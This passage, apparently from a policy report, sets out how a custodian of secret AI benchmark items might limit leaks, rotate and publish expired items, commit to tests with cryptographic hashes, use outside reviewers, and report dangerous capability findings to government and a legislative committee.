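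The custodian can also use the log to replace items according to use instead of age. Suppose, for illustration, that an item has a 2% chance of leaking each time the custodian sends it to a developer. With 12 models each tested twice a year, the chance that it has leaked is 22% after six months and 38% after a year. Replacing half the items every six months would keep each one in use for no more than a year.

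Real leaks won't be independent in this way, because one company that stores the prompts sent to its models could collect the whole set at once. The custodian should keep a reserve of test items that it rarely uses, and compare each model's scores on reserve and regular items. The reserve items may simply be harder, so the comparison has to include rival companies' models. If only one company's models do much worse on the reserve, the custodian should investigate and replace the regular set.

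Expired items should become public within about 30 days, along with the answers, the models' responses and any corrections. Publishing them will help developers learn the test's style, but it will also let outsiders find faults that may affect live items. The exceptions are items that would help an attacker, such as a weapons question or a working route into a common type of network. Only reviewers with security clearance should check those.

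### Checking scores without the questions

Outsiders can check a lot before test items expire. Epoch AI publishes 12 FrontierMath problems and lets readers inspect logs of models' attempts at public problems. A custodian could do the same, but it should choose which items to publish by lottery, since otherwise it might pick its best ones.

The custodian can prove that it didn't change the test after seeing the results. Before testing, it runs the items, answers and scoring software through a program that produces a short code, called a cryptographic hash, and publishes the code. Changing a single character would produce a different code, and nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the questions. When the items expire, the custodian publishes the files so that anyone can recompute the code and rescore the models' answers. A matching code shows that the custodian kept to the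 original test, but the original test could still have been bad.

Finding faulty test items early requires outside reviewers who agree to keep the items secret. They don't need to see many. If 42% of items are faulty, as in FrontierMath, a random sample of ten has a better than 99% chance of including at least one faulty item. If only 5% are faulty, the sample needs about 45 items for a 90% chance.

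Reviewers also have to recognise faults, and FrontierMath's expert reviewers often missed them. AI-assisted review found many of those errors, but sending live items to a company's model exposes those items again. The custodian could first check items with an open-weight model on its own computers, then use the strongest commercial models on items about to expire.

### Telling government about dangerous results

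The custodian should agree on a reporting route before it starts any test that could produce a dangerous result, as with the biological human-uplift study. Staff who confirm such a result would tell two named officials and the company's head of security the same day, over a secure channel. The company could dispute the finding but not delay the warning.

The custodian and the agency would then have two weeks to decide what to publish. They should give a written reason for anything they withhold and set an expiry date, perhaps six months away, when they must renew the decision or release the information. Each quarter the custodian could publish how many models had a withheld finding, without naming them. With only 12 models under test, outsiders may still guess which ones.

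Officials might also keep a result secret because it embarrasses a company they favour, or because they have no plan for dealing with it. The custodian therefore needs a second recipient who doesn't answer to the same minister, such as a legislative committee whose members and staff can read classified material. It should send the committee the same report it sends the agency, so that the committee doesn't depend on the agency's account of what the test found.
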